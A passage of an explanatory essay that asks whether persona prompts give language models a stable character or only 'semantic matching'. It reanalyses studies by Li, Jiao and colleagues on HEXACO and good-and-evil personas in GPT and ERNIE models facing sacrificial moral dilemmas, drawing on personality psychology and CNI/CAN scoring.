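# Does persona prompting give language models a stable character, or only semantic matching?

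## What would it mean for a persona prompt to give a model a character?

Persona prompting means instructing a language model, in ordinary text, to answer as a described person or with described traits. It does not change the model's weights, the numerical settings that result from training. Companies use it to give a chatbot a particular manner. Researchers use it to simulate survey respondents, or to test whether a model solves more arithmetic problems when the prompt calls it a mathematician. Psychologists have also used it to study moral judgment. They tell a model that it is honest, kind, or ruthless, give it a dilemma, and compare its choice with the choices people make.

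The effect of a persona prompt is disputed. A model given an honest persona may have something like an honest character, so that an observer can predict its conduct in one case from its conduct in another. Or it may only produce text that usually appears with the word "honest". Li, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphized Alignment of Large Language Models and Its Impact on Moral Judgment*, concluded that models with personality prompts form their own patterns of moral judgment through "algorithm-driven semantic matching". That phrase suggests the second possibility, but both it and the word "character" are less clear than they seem.

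### From prompt to persona

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write this as P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), the probability of the next token given all the tokens so far, which are called the context. Training adjusts the network's weights until its predictions fit a large collection of human writing. To produce an answer, a program picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the context and repeats the step until the answer is complete. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers on different runs, unless the program always picks the most likely token.

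A persona prompt affects a model only through its context. It puts a description before the question, so the probability of every later token also depends on that description. The simplest persona prompt is a single sentence. In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2025) gave seven models 162 personas by completing the sentence "You are a …" with, for example, an occupation, a nationality or a political figure. Where a model allowed it, they put the sentence in the system message, which holds standing instructions and comes before the user's text.

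Personality prompts are usually a little longer. For a high level of honesty, Li and colleagues told the model that it was a character with traits such as honesty, fairness, sincerity, modesty and a lack of greed. For a low level, they told it that it was a character who did not have those traits, and listed the same five. The low prompt did not use words such as "deceitful" or "arrogant".

A model with no persona prompt still has a default persona. Shanahan and colleagues note that companies try to make their dialogue systems friendly, helpful and polite, partly through prompts that the user never sees and partly through fine-tuning, which is further training after the model has learned to predict text. Every assigned persona therefore competes with the default one, and an experiment without a persona prompt measures the model with its default persona.

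### What psychologists ask of a trait

A trait is a lasting tendency to think, feel or act in a certain way. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* requires these patterns to be consistent over time and across relevant situations. A useful trait should also predict outcomes. *Does Intraindividual Variability of Personality States Improve Perspective Taking?* reports that the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability) reliably predict academic performance and well-being, among other outcomes. *Conceptual and methodological issues in the study of the personality-and-culture relationship* points out that one can only infer a disposition from behaviour, experience and their consequences. This applies to both people and chatbots, so whether a persona prompt gives a model a character is an empirical question.

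People meet the standard less well than one might expect. In 1968 the psychologist Walter Mischel reviewed the evidence and found that trait scores correlate only weakly with what a person does on a single occasion. Someone who scores high on conscientiousness may well hand in an essay late. *How Similar Are Students' Aggregated State Emotions to Their Self-Reported Trait Emotions?* describes a crisis in personality psychology that culminated in Mischel dismissing stable traits for lack of evidence. The dispute that followed became known as the person–situation debate.

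Seymour Epstein replied that a single act is a poor measure of a person's disposition, because it also depends on mood, company and luck. Those influences change from one occasion to the next, so averaging over many acts tends to cancel them out and leave the effect of disposition. People can therefore have traits even if situations strongly affect what they do.

People's average behaviour is much more consistent than their behaviour at single moments. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* reports intraclass correlations of 0.18 to 0.33 for Big Five behaviour from moment to moment. An intraclass correlation is the share of the total variation that lies between people, so most of the variation here lies within individuals. It is also the expected correlation between two single moments. If single moments correlate at r, averages over n comparable moments correlate at nr / (1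 + (n − 1)r), which is the Spearman–Brown formula. With twenty moments in each average, 0.18 rises to 0.81 and 0.33 to 0.91.

William Fleeson's whole trait theory defines a trait as a distribution of behaviour, so variation is part of the trait. A personality state has the same content as a trait but lasts a shorter time, and everyone eventually passes through the whole range of states. An introvert has talkative evenings, but fewer than an extravert. The centre and shape of each person's distribution persist.

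Some of the variation is systematic. *Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation* describes a study of Dutch and Italian students in which the person, the situation and the interaction between the two each explained about 12 per cent of the variance in the Big Five. In a later study of Dutch students, which added ratings by peers, the person and the interaction each explained about 20 per cent and the situation about 12. The interaction reflects how particular people respond to particular situations. For example, one student might be agreeable in a quarrel and disagreeable over a game, while another is the reverse, and a friend who knows them both could predict this.

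A persona therefore does not need to be perfectly constant. A ruthless character who softens towards a child is still the same character, and a model that plays him this way has not failed. For a model, stable character can mean a pattern of judgment and action that persists across wordings, situations and time, and lets an observer predict new behaviour. In Epstein and Fleeson's sense, such a pattern persists if its average and profile stay steady, even if single answers vary.

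Stability over time also means something different for a persona than for a person. A person's temperament lasts for years without reminders, but a prompted persona lasts only while its description is in the context, so even a very steady persona is less durable than a human trait. One can still ask whether the persona survives a long conversation and whether it comes back the same each time somebody uses the prompt.

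Changes in a model's answers should count against a persona when the situation has not changed. Prompt sensitivity is a change in answers caused by a difference in wording or format that leaves the meaning the same. People's answers to questionnaires also shift with wording, so the issue is one of degree. To control for wording, Luz de Araujo and Roth tested 162 personas alongside "helpful assistant" and 29 paraphrases of it, assuming that any differences among these thirty come from wording alone. Answers varied more across the real personas than across the paraphrases in every model and on every dataset. Some paraphrases were loose, such as "dependable underling" and "proficient sidekick", so the control probably overstates the effect of wording, which makes the finding somewhat stronger. But the finding only concerns differences between personas, and a model could answer very differently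 as a poet and as a surgeon without being consistent as a surgeon.

### Three readings of "semantic matching"

Semantic matching, in its broad sense, means producing the answer whose text is most closely associated with the prompt's text. This definition is ambiguous because "associated" can refer to words or to ideas.

On the word-level reading, answers follow shared or similar words, whatever the sentences mean. On the concept-level reading, they follow what texts generally associate with a trait, in effect a stereotype of it. The two honesty prompts described above can separate these readings because they list the same five traits but differ by a negation. A model that matches words should answer in much the same way under either prompt, while one that matches concepts should answer differently. Replacing "honest" and "modest" in the first prompt with "upright" and "unassuming" should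 hardly change the answers of a model that matches concepts, but may well change those of a model that matches words. The word-level reading could also allow for different answers to the two honesty prompts, since "not" is a word with associations of its own. But if those associations depend on what "not" negates, the explanation relies on the meaning of sentences and is no longer distinct from the concept-level reading.

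Concept-level matching is much harder to tell from stable character, and the dispute is largely about this distinction. Suppose a model drew on the same stereotype of an honest person in every situation. Its answers would be predictable, and by the behavioural definition it would have a stable character, though a borrowed and rather conventional one. It would then be wrong to call this "only semantic matching", because the matching would produce the character.

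Still, semantic matching and a stable character can produce different behavior. A stereotype matched to the prompt may weaken when something else in the context has a stronger influence, such as forty turns of friendly conversation, an unusual answer format, or a practical task in place of a questionnaire. A stable character should persist in such cases, at least on average. It need not resemble real people, however. Where honest people decide a case differently from the way books and web pages portray them, concept-level matching should reproduce the portrayal. A model that does so simulates honest people poorly, but its behavior may still be entirely stable.

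A third use of the phrase is as a general remark that a language model computes all its output from text. This is true whether the model constantly contradicts itself or is always consistent, so no experiment could count for or against it.

### Role play without an actor

Sceptics usually cite the paper on role play by Shanahan and colleagues. Li and colleagues cite it for the statement that models decide by semantic matching, although that phrase does not occur in the May 2023 text. Shanahan and colleagues argue that a dialogue prompt describes a part, somewhat like the opening of a play. The model's task is to continue the text in a way that fits its training data, and if it has generalised well, the most plausible continuation is what somebody who fits the description would say. It can draw on the many characters in the novels, screenplays, biographies and interviews in that data. As the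 conversation grows, it extends or overwrites the brief opening description, and the part changes accordingly.

They think the model is closer to a performer in improvised theatre than to an actor who has studied one role in advance. At any moment, many characters are consistent with the text so far. The model keeps a distribution over them, which they call a superposition, and each new sentence narrows it. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions, in which a person asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it. At the end, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. But if the person regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits them just as well, because it had never settled on one. (They concede in a footnote that the model could settle on one by recording it in hidden notes.) They argue that characters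 work in the same way, and that the model is "role-play all the way down", with no authentic voice behind the characters.

This is a serious challenge to the view that a persona prompt installs a self, but a weaker one to stable character in the behavioural sense. In twenty questions, many objects may remain possible, but each is consistent with all the answers so far. Similarly, a distribution over honest characters could give honest answers nearly every time. The paper does not dispute this. It also describes the model as continuing the speech of somebody who fits a description, which fits poorly with word-level matching and is much closer to concept-level matching.

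The paper also sets limits to its argument. It discusses base models, which have had no fine-tuning, whereas the chatbots most people use have all been fine-tuned. It calls the effect of fine-tuning on its metaphor "unclear" and suggests that the distinction between the simulator and the characters may start to break down. It also takes no position on whether a model represents characters internally, which leaves open the possibility that something inside the model corresponds to a trait.

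### Traits, dilemmas and effect sizes

Studies of persona and morality often take their traits from HEXACO, a personality model with six traits: honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness to experience. Honesty-humility, the main addition to the Big Five, covers sincerity, fairness, modesty and freedom from greed. Li and colleagues chose HEXACO because earlier research had found that it predicted unethical behaviour better than the Big Five. Researchers usually measure these traits with a questionnaire in which people rate statements about themselves, for example from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). A language model can fill in the same questionnaire, but its ratings describe a persona and may not match its later behaviour.

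The standard test of moral judgment is the sacrificial dilemma. For example, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Here the one death is a side effect of the rescue, but in other versions it is the means, as when the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man in front of it. The utilitarian answer is to accept the sacrifice because it saves more lives, while the rule-based, or deontological, answer is to refuse because killing is wrong. A respondent's utilitarian tendency is the share of dilemmas in which the person or model accepts the sacrifice. Despite its name, this measure does not distinguish a person who accepts out of concern for the five from one who accepts out of indifference to the one.

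To compare such shares, researchers often report an effect size, d, which is the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation (a measure of spread). By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The value of d depends heavily on which standard deviation is used. Suppose acceptance falls from 60 to 50 per cent when a prompt changes from "not honest" to "honest", and acceptance varies across dilemmas with a standard deviation of 20 points under each prompt. Then d is 10/20, or 0.5. But if nearly every dilemma drops by about the same amount, the standard deviation of the drops may be only 5 points, and dividing by that gives a d of 2 for the same change. The values that Li and colleagues report are of the second kind, because each equals the t statistic from a paired comparison divided by the square root of 60, the number of dilemmas. The conventional labels are meant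 for the first kind, so a "large" d from a paired comparison can go with a modest shift in what a model chooses.

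## Where does the semantic-matching claim come from, and what did its study find?

The claim comes from six researchers in China, four of them at Beijing Normal University, who posted their study as a preprint in March 2026. The journal *Acta Psychologica Sinica* printed a version in July, titled *Personality-based alignment of large language models and its impact on moral judgment* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2026). The study tested whether a short personality prompt can change a model's moral choices without further training. The researchers regard a strong leaning towards utilitarian answers as a risk and hoped that the right persona would weaken it. In an earlier paper, *当AI“具有”人格* ("When AI 'Possesses' Personality"), members of the group found that good and evil personas change models' moral judgments (Jiao, Li and colleagues, 2025).

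The English full text of the preprint is a machine translation, and some of it probably never belonged to the study. It includes a formula for "personality intensity" that isn't used in the results, and long character sketches where the journal's Chinese table has one-sentence prompts. In one passage the raters sort stories into six types, but later they score each story from 1 to 5. The journal's tables are the safer source for prompts, scores and acceptance rates. The translation and the journal agree on the direction of the effects in all 24 comparisons.

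### Giving three models a trait

Study 1 tested whether prompts could produce the six HEXACO traits at all. The researchers used two American models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and a Chinese one, Baidu's ERNIE 3.5. Each prompt dealt with one trait. The high prompt for agreeableness described a character who was forgiving, gentle, easygoing and patient, and the one for conscientiousness listed discipline, diligence, perfectionism and care. As with honesty-humility, each low prompt repeated the high prompt's description in negated form. The prompts came in three versions, for a "character", a "male character" and a "female character", and a baseline condition specified no personality.

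The models then rated themselves from 1 to 5 on the ten questionnaire statements for the trait being tested. They did this five times per condition, each time in a new conversation. Three models, six traits, three levels, three gender versions and five repetitions make 810 observations.

As a second check, the models wrote very short first-person stories that had to show the character's personality without naming it. Fifteen psychology students, who did not know a machine had written the stories, rated how clearly each one expressed the trait. The full text lists 162 stories, while an early abstract lists 108. The other 54 are probably the stories written without a personality prompt.

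Li and colleagues found that the prompt significantly affected the questionnaire answers in 17 of 18 combinations of model and trait, and the stories in 14 of 18, although each comparison of stories had only three per level. GPT-4's answers changed the most. Its average for conscientiousness was 1.35 with the low prompt, 4.46 with no prompt and 4.95 with the high prompt. Except on emotionality, the default personas scored much closer to the high prompts than to the low ones, so the low prompts usually had more room to change the answers.

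The questionnaire is a rather easy test because some statements nearly repeat the prompt. For example, a model told that it is a perfectionist must then say whether others call it a perfectionist. A good score may therefore show only that the model can restate its instructions. The stories are harder to pass by restating the prompt, because the model has to invent behavior that fits the description.

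The one failure on the questionnaire was ERNIE's honesty-humility score. The model rated itself 4.21 with the high prompt and 3.68 with the low one, and the difference was not significant. Yet the students rated its stories 4.13 and 1.67, so it could write a dishonest character even though it did not consistently describe itself as one.

### Sixty dilemmas

Study 2 dropped the baseline and tested each model on 60 sacrificial dilemmas under each of the remaining 36 prompts, with one dilemma per conversation, for a total of 6,480 conversations. The model had to answer yes or no. In half of the dilemmas, the death is a side effect. For example, a worker in a nuclear plant can save himself and three others by venting radioactive material into an area where it will kill a colleague. In the other half, the death is the means of saving others, as when a doctor kills a healthy patient for his organs.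 Half of each kind put the decision-maker's own life at stake.

The human participants were 215 Chinese adults from an online platform, with an average age of about 31. They judged the same dilemmas and filled in the personality questionnaire a day later. For each trait, the researchers compared the highest-scoring 27 per cent with the lowest-scoring 27 per cent, about 58 people in each group.

The table gives the percentage of sacrifices that respondents accepted at the high and low levels of each trait, followed by d in brackets. A minus sign means respondents at the high level accepted fewer, and "n.s." marks a difference that was not statistically significant.

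| Trait | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | ERNIE 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty-humility | 45 / 51 (−0.30) | 27 / 99 (−1.73) | 13 / 97 (−2.53) | 45 / 100 (−1.20) |
| Agreeableness | 54 / 44 (+0.51) | 30 / 98 (−1.51) | 15 / 74 (−1.38) | 53 / 95 (−0.86) |
| Conscientiousness | 55 / 50 (+0.38) | 47 / 68 (−0.54) | 19 / 28 (−0.26) | 67 / 83 (−0.47) |
| Extraversion | 59 / 44 (+0.87) | 56 / 26 (+0.79) | 32 / 17 (+0.62) | 88 / 88 (n.s.) |
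| Emotionality | 51 / 48 (n.s.) | 51 / 36 (+0.47) | 8 / 26 (−0.52) | 89 / 58 (+0.81) |
| Openness | 64 / 47 (+0.89) | 46 / 47 (n.s.) | 19 / 34 (−0.51) | 73 / 49 (+0.55) |

Honesty-humility lowered acceptance of sacrifices in people and in all three models. Earlier research cited by Li and colleagues had similarly found that people high in this trait make fewer utilitarian choices and show more norm sensitivity, meaning that their choices depend more on whether an act breaks a moral rule. More agreeable and more conscientious people accepted more sacrifices, but models with the corresponding prompts accepted fewer. Emotionality and openness had different effects in different models.

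The researchers predicted that honesty-humility, agreeableness and conscientiousness would lower acceptance in both people and models, and that the other three traits would make no difference to either. Every model matched the predictions for the first three traits, which mattered most to the theory, but people did so only for honesty-humility, where the gap was just six points. People's largest gaps were for openness and extraversion, where the researchers had expected none.

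### From a mixed pattern to a mechanism

The claim comes at the end of the discussion of Study 2. After listing the agreements and reversals, Li and colleagues conclude that the models' judgments are neither wholly independent of human psychology nor a simple copy of it, and they attribute the difference to "algorithm-driven semantic matching". The exact English wording comes from a translation program, and the phrase does not appear in the study's abstracts.

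Much of this follows from the data. The models' results agree with human results on honesty-humility, and two of the three models also agree on extraversion, so their pattern partly resembles the human one, though the reversals show that it is not a copy. But "semantic matching" is a mechanism, and the researchers did not test one. They did not vary how closely the prompt's words or ideas matched a dilemma, or measure how strongly Chinese or English texts associate, say, patience with refusing to kill.

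The researchers treated semantic matching as a premise. In the introduction, before presenting any data, they contrast human moral judgment, which involves emotion, competing values and social norms, with models' decisions, which they take to rest on semantic matching. They then use this idea to explain every kind of result. When models agree with people, the models may have learned a human association from text. When they disagree, associations in text may differ from those that people form in society. ERNIE may differ from the GPT models because its training texts may be different. Each explanation is reasonable, but together they leave no result that could have counted against the idea. The researchers also suggest an explanation that has little to do with matching, which is that companies train models to avoid harmful output, and this training may mask or reverse the effect of a trait.

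They also suggest that a personality prompt mainly changes a model's linguistic style. That is hard to reconcile with Study 2, in which the models could answer only yes or no. GPT-4's choices changed in that study, from accepting 13 per cent of the sacrifices to accepting 97 per cent.

The high and low prompts shared trait words, but the answers to them differed significantly in 16 of 18 comparisons, which counts against the simplest word-matching explanation. ERNIE's extraversion result looks more like word matching, with 88 per cent acceptance under both prompts, and the students also found no significant difference between its outgoing and reserved stories. However, the extraversion prompt is unusually awkward, because the high version already contains phrases such as "not so quiet", which the low version negates again.

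Li, Jiao and colleagues also made a claim that seems to favour stable character. In the abstract of *Personalized Alignment of Large Language Models and Its Impact on Moral Judgment* that the journal put online before the final version, they concluded that the three models show "stable and distinguishable personality tendencies" which prompts can activate. In the printed abstract, they claim only that models can "effectively manifest" the HEXACO traits by following prompts. The printed wording is better, because Study 1 tested only whether a persona gives similar scores when the same prompt comes with the same questionnaire. GPT-4's conscientious persona did, with a standard deviation of 0.07 points, but the scores of ERNIE's dishonest persona varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.93. Neither figure shows whether a persona stays stable when the prompt is paraphrased, the task changes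 or the conversation is long.

Study 2 contains better evidence of consistency, but it has to be inferred from the reported standard deviations. For every dilemma, the researchers averaged three answers, one for each gender version of the prompt. If the three versions always agreed, each average would be 0 or 1, and an overall acceptance rate of 0.13 would have a standard deviation of √(0.13 × 0.87), or 0.34. The journal reports 0.33 for the honest GPT-4 persona, so its three versions must have agreed on nearly every dilemma, disagreeing on roughly 2 of the 60. The same calculation gives roughly 9 disagreements for GPT-3.5 and 11 for ERNIE. If each answer had been an independent draw at the model's overall rate, the versions would have disagreed on about 20, 35 and 45 dilemmas respectively. The honest personas were therefore fairly consistent about which sacrifices to accept, even when the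 prompt changed slightly. This is only modest evidence of stable character, because the change was just a word about gender, and a model run with little randomness would show such agreement more easily.

The models' self-ratings predicted these choices poorly. ERNIE's ratings of its own honesty hardly moved, but its acceptance of sacrifices rose from 45 to 100 per cent. For conscientiousness, GPT-4's ratings moved by 3.6 points out of a possible 4, more than those of any other model, but its acceptance moved by only 9 percentage points, the least of the three. With three models this could be coincidence, but the trait scores often failed to predict conduct, which is what psychologists want them to do.

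### Having a trait and being told to have it

The human comparison has a deeper problem, because the people in Study 2 had a trait to some degree, whereas the models were told to play someone with or without it.

One difference is that the prompts create a stronger contrast than the human sample does. The least honest 27 per cent of an online sample are presumably still ordinary people who tell the truth most of the time. The low prompt describes somebody who lacks honesty, fairness, sincerity and modesty altogether, so its larger effect is not surprising. A participant's answers could also be affected by age, sex and five other traits, while the prompt specifies only one trait and the model fills in the rest. More than two thirds of the participants were women, so if men and women differed both in a trait and in their choices, part of the apparent effect of the trait would be an effect of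 sex.

The closest human equivalent to a prompted model is a person asked to play the same character. That person might also accept nearly every sacrifice when playing someone unforgiving and harsh. Li and colleagues attribute the models' extreme answers to a lack of empathy and reflection, but without testing human role-players, nobody can tell how much comes from the models and how much from the instruction. A group average also hides extremes. If half of the 58 people in a group accepted every sacrifice and the other half accepted none, the average would be a moderate 50 per cent.

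Agreeableness is the clearest case of reversal, but even there the comparison with people is loose. A real person with a low score may be stubborn or quick to criticise. GPT-3.5, told to play a character who was not forgiving, gentle, easygoing or patient, accepted 98 per cent of the sacrifices, almost as many as with the low-honesty prompt. It seems to have treated a lack of kindness as something close to malice. A prompt describing a blunt, stubborn but decent person may or may not have brought its answers closer to the human result. The study used only one wording for each trait and level, so the reversal could be due to the wording as much as to the trait.

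The researchers write that high honesty-humility, agreeableness and conscientiousness *reduced* utilitarian choices, but Study 2 compared high prompts only with low ones and had no unprompted baseline. Most of the difference may have come from the low prompts raising acceptance of those choices. Study 1 makes this quite plausible for honesty-humility, since GPT-4 rated itself at 4.51 without a prompt, 4.83 with the high prompt and 2.01 with the low one. If its choices followed the same pattern, adding an honest persona to an ordinary chatbot would change them very little.

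The score mixes concern for the many with indifference to the one, and it may also reflect a tendency to agree with the text, because "yes" was the utilitarian answer in every dilemma. ERNIE's dishonest persona said yes to all 60 dilemmas in all three gender versions. Its own life was not at stake in half of them, so self-interest cannot explain the whole result. It may have said yes because more people would live, or just as plausibly because it was playing a villain.

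### What the effect sizes measure

Neither the d of 2.53 for GPT-4 nor the d of 0.30 for people measures differences between individuals, so the two figures do not show that honesty-humility is about eight times as powerful in the model.

Li and colleagues treated each dilemma as one observation, and their d is t divided by √60, or about 7.75. For GPT-4, this gives 19.63 / 7.75 = 2.53. The model's acceptance changed by 84 points on average, so the standard deviation of the changes must have been about 33 points. This measures how much the change varied between dilemmas, not how much honest or dishonest individuals vary within each group, which a person-level d would take into account.

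The human standard deviations are smaller, partly because each human rate averages about 58 people, which removes much of the noise, while each model rate averages three answers. A smaller standard deviation makes d larger, so effects of very different sizes can have similar values of d. In the table, d is 0.87 for extraversion in people and 0.86 for agreeableness in ERNIE, but the first is a gap of 15 points and the second a gap of 42. The raw rates also give a different ratio for honesty-humility. The gap is 84 points in GPT-4 and 6 in people, which makes the effect fourteen times as large in GPT-4, though this still compares an extreme instruction with an ordinary difference between participants.

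Because the significance tests use dilemmas as observations, they indicate whether a difference would probably recur with similar dilemmas, but not whether it would recur with other people. If participants' individual acceptance rates had a standard deviation of 20 points (an assumed figure), the gap between two random groups of 58 would have a standard error of 20 × √(2/58), or 3.7 points. The ten-point gap for agreeableness is 2.7 times that and would be unlikely to arise by chance. The gaps for honesty-humility and conscientiousness, at six and five points, are 1.6 and 1.3 times the standard error, so chance could easily produce them.

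On that assumption, the evidence for a reversal is decent for agreeableness and weak for conscientiousness. The agreement between people and models about honesty-humility is less certain than the paper suggests, although earlier research on people makes it more credible. Li and colleagues also infer that models and people share a moral logic based on "Stability", a broader factor that combines honesty-humility, agreeableness and conscientiousness, but their human results differ from the models' results on two of those three traits.

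The results may not carry over to current systems either. All three models date from 2023 or earlier, and the researchers ran every test in Chinese, which they acknowledge may have affected the answers. Others have since run similar studies with newer models. Beautiful Minds' *What AI Gets Wrong When It Plays a Personality* describes one that compared 404 people with 2,092 responses from models including GPT-4.1.

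### The best case for the authors

The semantic-matching explanation is still better supported than the study's argument for it suggests, if it means concept-level matching. For agreeableness and, less certainly, conscientiousness, the models acted as readers would expect a gentle or careful character to act, but gentle and careful people acted differently. The researchers stated this expectation in their own hypotheses.

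This view also fits the sizes of the effects. In all three models the gap in acceptance was largest for honesty-humility, smaller for agreeableness and smallest for conscientiousness (84, 59 and 9 points for GPT-4). Honesty and fairness are moral qualities, gentleness is somewhat less so, and people can be diligent in a bad cause. The order was different in humans, for whom agreeableness had a larger effect than honesty-humility. Emotionality and openness have no obvious moral stereotype, so a model's answer could depend on its other training, which would explain why the three models disagree about those traits. The explanation is after the fact, but it could be tested by asking people beforehand which choice they expect from each character.

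There is also a theoretical argument. Xie and Qiu (2026) argue in *Simulating Human Participants with Large Language Models* that training compresses regularities in text, and that this compression does not easily capture the inner structure of individual differences. A model could then learn the general idea of an agreeable person without learning how agreeableness combines with a real person's other characteristics. That would explain the gap between the models' agreeable characters and the agreeable participants.

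None of this favours matching over stable character, however, because a model that always drew on the same stereotype would show both.

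## Does a model told to be good or evil judge as good or evil people do?

In all sixty dilemmas in the HEXACO study, the sacrifice broke a moral rule and also brought the better outcome, so the study could not show why a persona accepted it. Comparing evil personas with evil people requires dilemmas that vary separately whether the act breaks a rule and whether it brings the better outcome.

### Separating the rule from the outcome

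Gawronski and colleagues published a set of such dilemmas in 2017. *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, a published response to the group, explains that they wrote new stories that vary the usual links between acting, breaking a norm and improving the outcome. This gives four kinds of dilemma, which the table illustrates with an invented doctor. The symbols p₁ to p₄ stand for the share of each kind in which a respondent acts.

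| | Acting does more good than harm | Acting does more harm than good |
|---|---|---|
| **A norm forbids the act** | p₁: kill a patient to keep a deadly infection from dozens of people | p₂: kill a patient to spare dozens of people a mild fever |
| **A norm demands the act** | p₃: treat a dying patient, though dozens of people will catch a mild fever | p₄: treat a dying patient, though dozens of people will catch a deadly infection |

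The ordinary sacrificial dilemma is at the top left. Someone who cares about outcomes will act more often in the left column than in the right, and someone who cares about norms will act more often in the bottom row than in the top.

Gawronski and colleagues turned this into the CNI model, named after consequences, norms and inaction. It assumes that a respondent goes through up to three steps. With probability C, the consequences settle the matter. If they do not, the norm settles it with probability N. If neither does, the respondent falls back on a general preference and stays inactive with probability I. The chances of acting are then:

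p₁ = C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

p₂ = (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

p₃ = C + (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

p₄ = (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

Subtracting p₂ from p₁ leaves C, and subtracting p₂ from p₄ leaves (1 − C)N. In practice a program searches for the values that best fit the answers of a whole group, because the 24 dilemmas in the set are too few for a reliable estimate of one person. That is awkward for personality research, which needs a score for each person to correlate with that person's traits. (A version from 2020 does estimate individuals.)

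Liu and Liao (2021), in *CAN Algorithm*, replaced the three steps with simple arithmetic that anyone can apply to a single respondent:

C = (p₁ − p₂ + p₃ − p₄) / 2

N = (p₃ − p₁ + p₄ − p₂) / 2

A = (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄) / 4

A is the overall tendency to act. They also objected to the order of steps in the CNI model. They argued that a person who considered consequences first and norms only afterwards would never feel torn between the two. Swapping the two steps also changes the formula for N. When they reanalysed the original data, however, both methods led to almost the same conclusions about group differences.

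Suppose a respondent gets six dilemmas of each kind and acts in three, one, five and three of them, so p₁ to p₄ are 3/6, 1/6, 5/6 and 3/6. Then C = (3/6 − 1/6 + 5/6 − 3/6) / 2 = 0.33, N = (5/6 − 3/6 + 3/6 − 1/6) / 2 = 0.33, and A = 12/24 = 0.5. This person gives outcomes and norms equal weight and has no general tendency to act. The CNI model gives the same C but an N of 0.33 / (1 − 0.33) = 0.5, because its N covers only the cases not already decided by consequences.

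The two methods also differ in the lowest value N can take. In the CNI model, N is a probability, so it cannot fall below 0. In CAN scoring, N runs from −1 to 1, and a respondent would score −1 by always acting when a norm forbade it and never acting when a norm demanded it.

### Sixteen kinds of good and evil

*When AI “possesses” personality* (Jiao, Li and colleagues, 2025), the earlier paper from the group behind the HEXACO study, used CAN scores to compare 370 people with GPT-4 and Baidu's ERNIE 4.0. Its traits build on the group's research into Chinese ideas of character, including *Good and evil in Chinese culture* (Jiao, Yang and colleagues, 2019). The four good traits are conscientiousness and integrity (one trait), altruism, benevolence and tolerance. The four evil traits are cruelty, hypocrisy, slander and treachery.

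Each prompt defined either the four good traits or the four evil ones, set each to high or low, and told the model to answer as that character. The counts in the tables show that the researchers crossed the traits, making sixteen combinations for each set, so a persona could be very cruel and given to slander but loyal and not at all hypocritical. The abstract gives a total of 4,832 observations from the two models. These comprise 832 runs through the dilemmas, 208 for each model and set of traits, and what appear to be 4,000 runs of a personality questionnaire, a few of which are missing from the tables.

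The "good" sample contains every combination of good traits, including personas low in all four, and the "evil" sample likewise includes personas without any evil trait. Half of each sample is high in any given trait, so the averages below do not describe a model told only to be good or only to be evil. U is the utilitarian tendency.

| | C | N | A | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
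| GPT-4, good traits | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4, evil traits | 0.20 | −0.21 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| ERNIE 4.0, good traits | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| ERNIE 4.0, evil traits | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.68 |

GPT-4's evil sample accepted about twice as many sacrifices as its good sample, but C was 0.20 in both, so the evil personas took no more account of outcomes than the good ones did. The samples differed in N, which fell from 0.39 in the good sample to −0.21 in the evil one. A traditional set of dilemmas would have made the evil personas look strongly utilitarian.

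The CAN formulas also let us estimate p₂, the rate at which people and GPT-4's personas did harm for no overall benefit. They imply that p₁ + p₂ = 2A − N, where p₁ is the rate of acting in the ordinary sacrificial dilemma. If U equals p₁, an assumption that fits the averages closely, then p₂ = 2A − N − U. This gives 22 per cent for people, 17 per cent for GPT-4's good sample and 52 per cent for its evil sample. By this estimate, GPT-4's evil personas broke a norm in about half of the cases where breaking it also made things worse, which is recognisably villainous and cannot be explained by concern for the greater number.

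The pooled averages hide the effect of individual traits, but it can be calculated from the correlations in the tables. When half of the runs have a trait at the high level and half at the low level, the gap between their average N scores is twice the correlation times the standard deviation of N. In GPT-4's evil sample, cruelty correlates with N at −0.61 and N has a standard deviation of 0.63, so the gap is 0.77, with cruel personas averaging about −0.59 and the others about 0.17. GPT-4's conscientious personas averaged about 0.73 and the unconscientious ones about 0.05. Both effects are large and in the direction one would expect of good and evil people.

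ERNIE 4.0 behaved quite differently. It followed the prompts closely on the questionnaire, where its average for conscientiousness and integrity was 2.48 out of 5 when the prompt set the trait low and 4.99 when it set it high. For slander, the averages were 1.79 and 4.63. But in the dilemmas it gave nearly the same answers whatever its persona. Cruel and uncruel personas differed in N by less than 0.01. N varied so little across all 208 runs of each sample, with standard deviations of 0.07 and 0.06, that no trait could have made much difference.

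By the same arithmetic, ERNIE nearly always acted when a norm and the outcome both favoured acting, almost never acted when both opposed it, and usually went with the outcome when the two conflicted. Wu and Deng, however, tested three open models in *What Counts Underlying LLMs’ Moral Dilemma Judgments?* and found that norms influenced their answers more than consequences did.

ERNIE's moral judgments thus barely changed with the persona. Given a cruel persona, ERNIE described itself as cruel but made nearly the same judgments as it did with a kind one. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a prompt gives a model one character that governs both how it describes itself and what it decides. It also qualifies the conclusion in Jiao and colleagues' abstract that good and evil personas significantly affect the models' moral judgments. That is true of GPT-4, but in ERNIE the few significant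 correlations are about 0.15 and correspond to differences of around 0.02 in N. The reason is unclear, but ERNIE models do not ignore personas altogether, since ERNIE 3.5, an earlier version, changed its choices a great deal under the HEXACO prompts.

### Four per cent against forty

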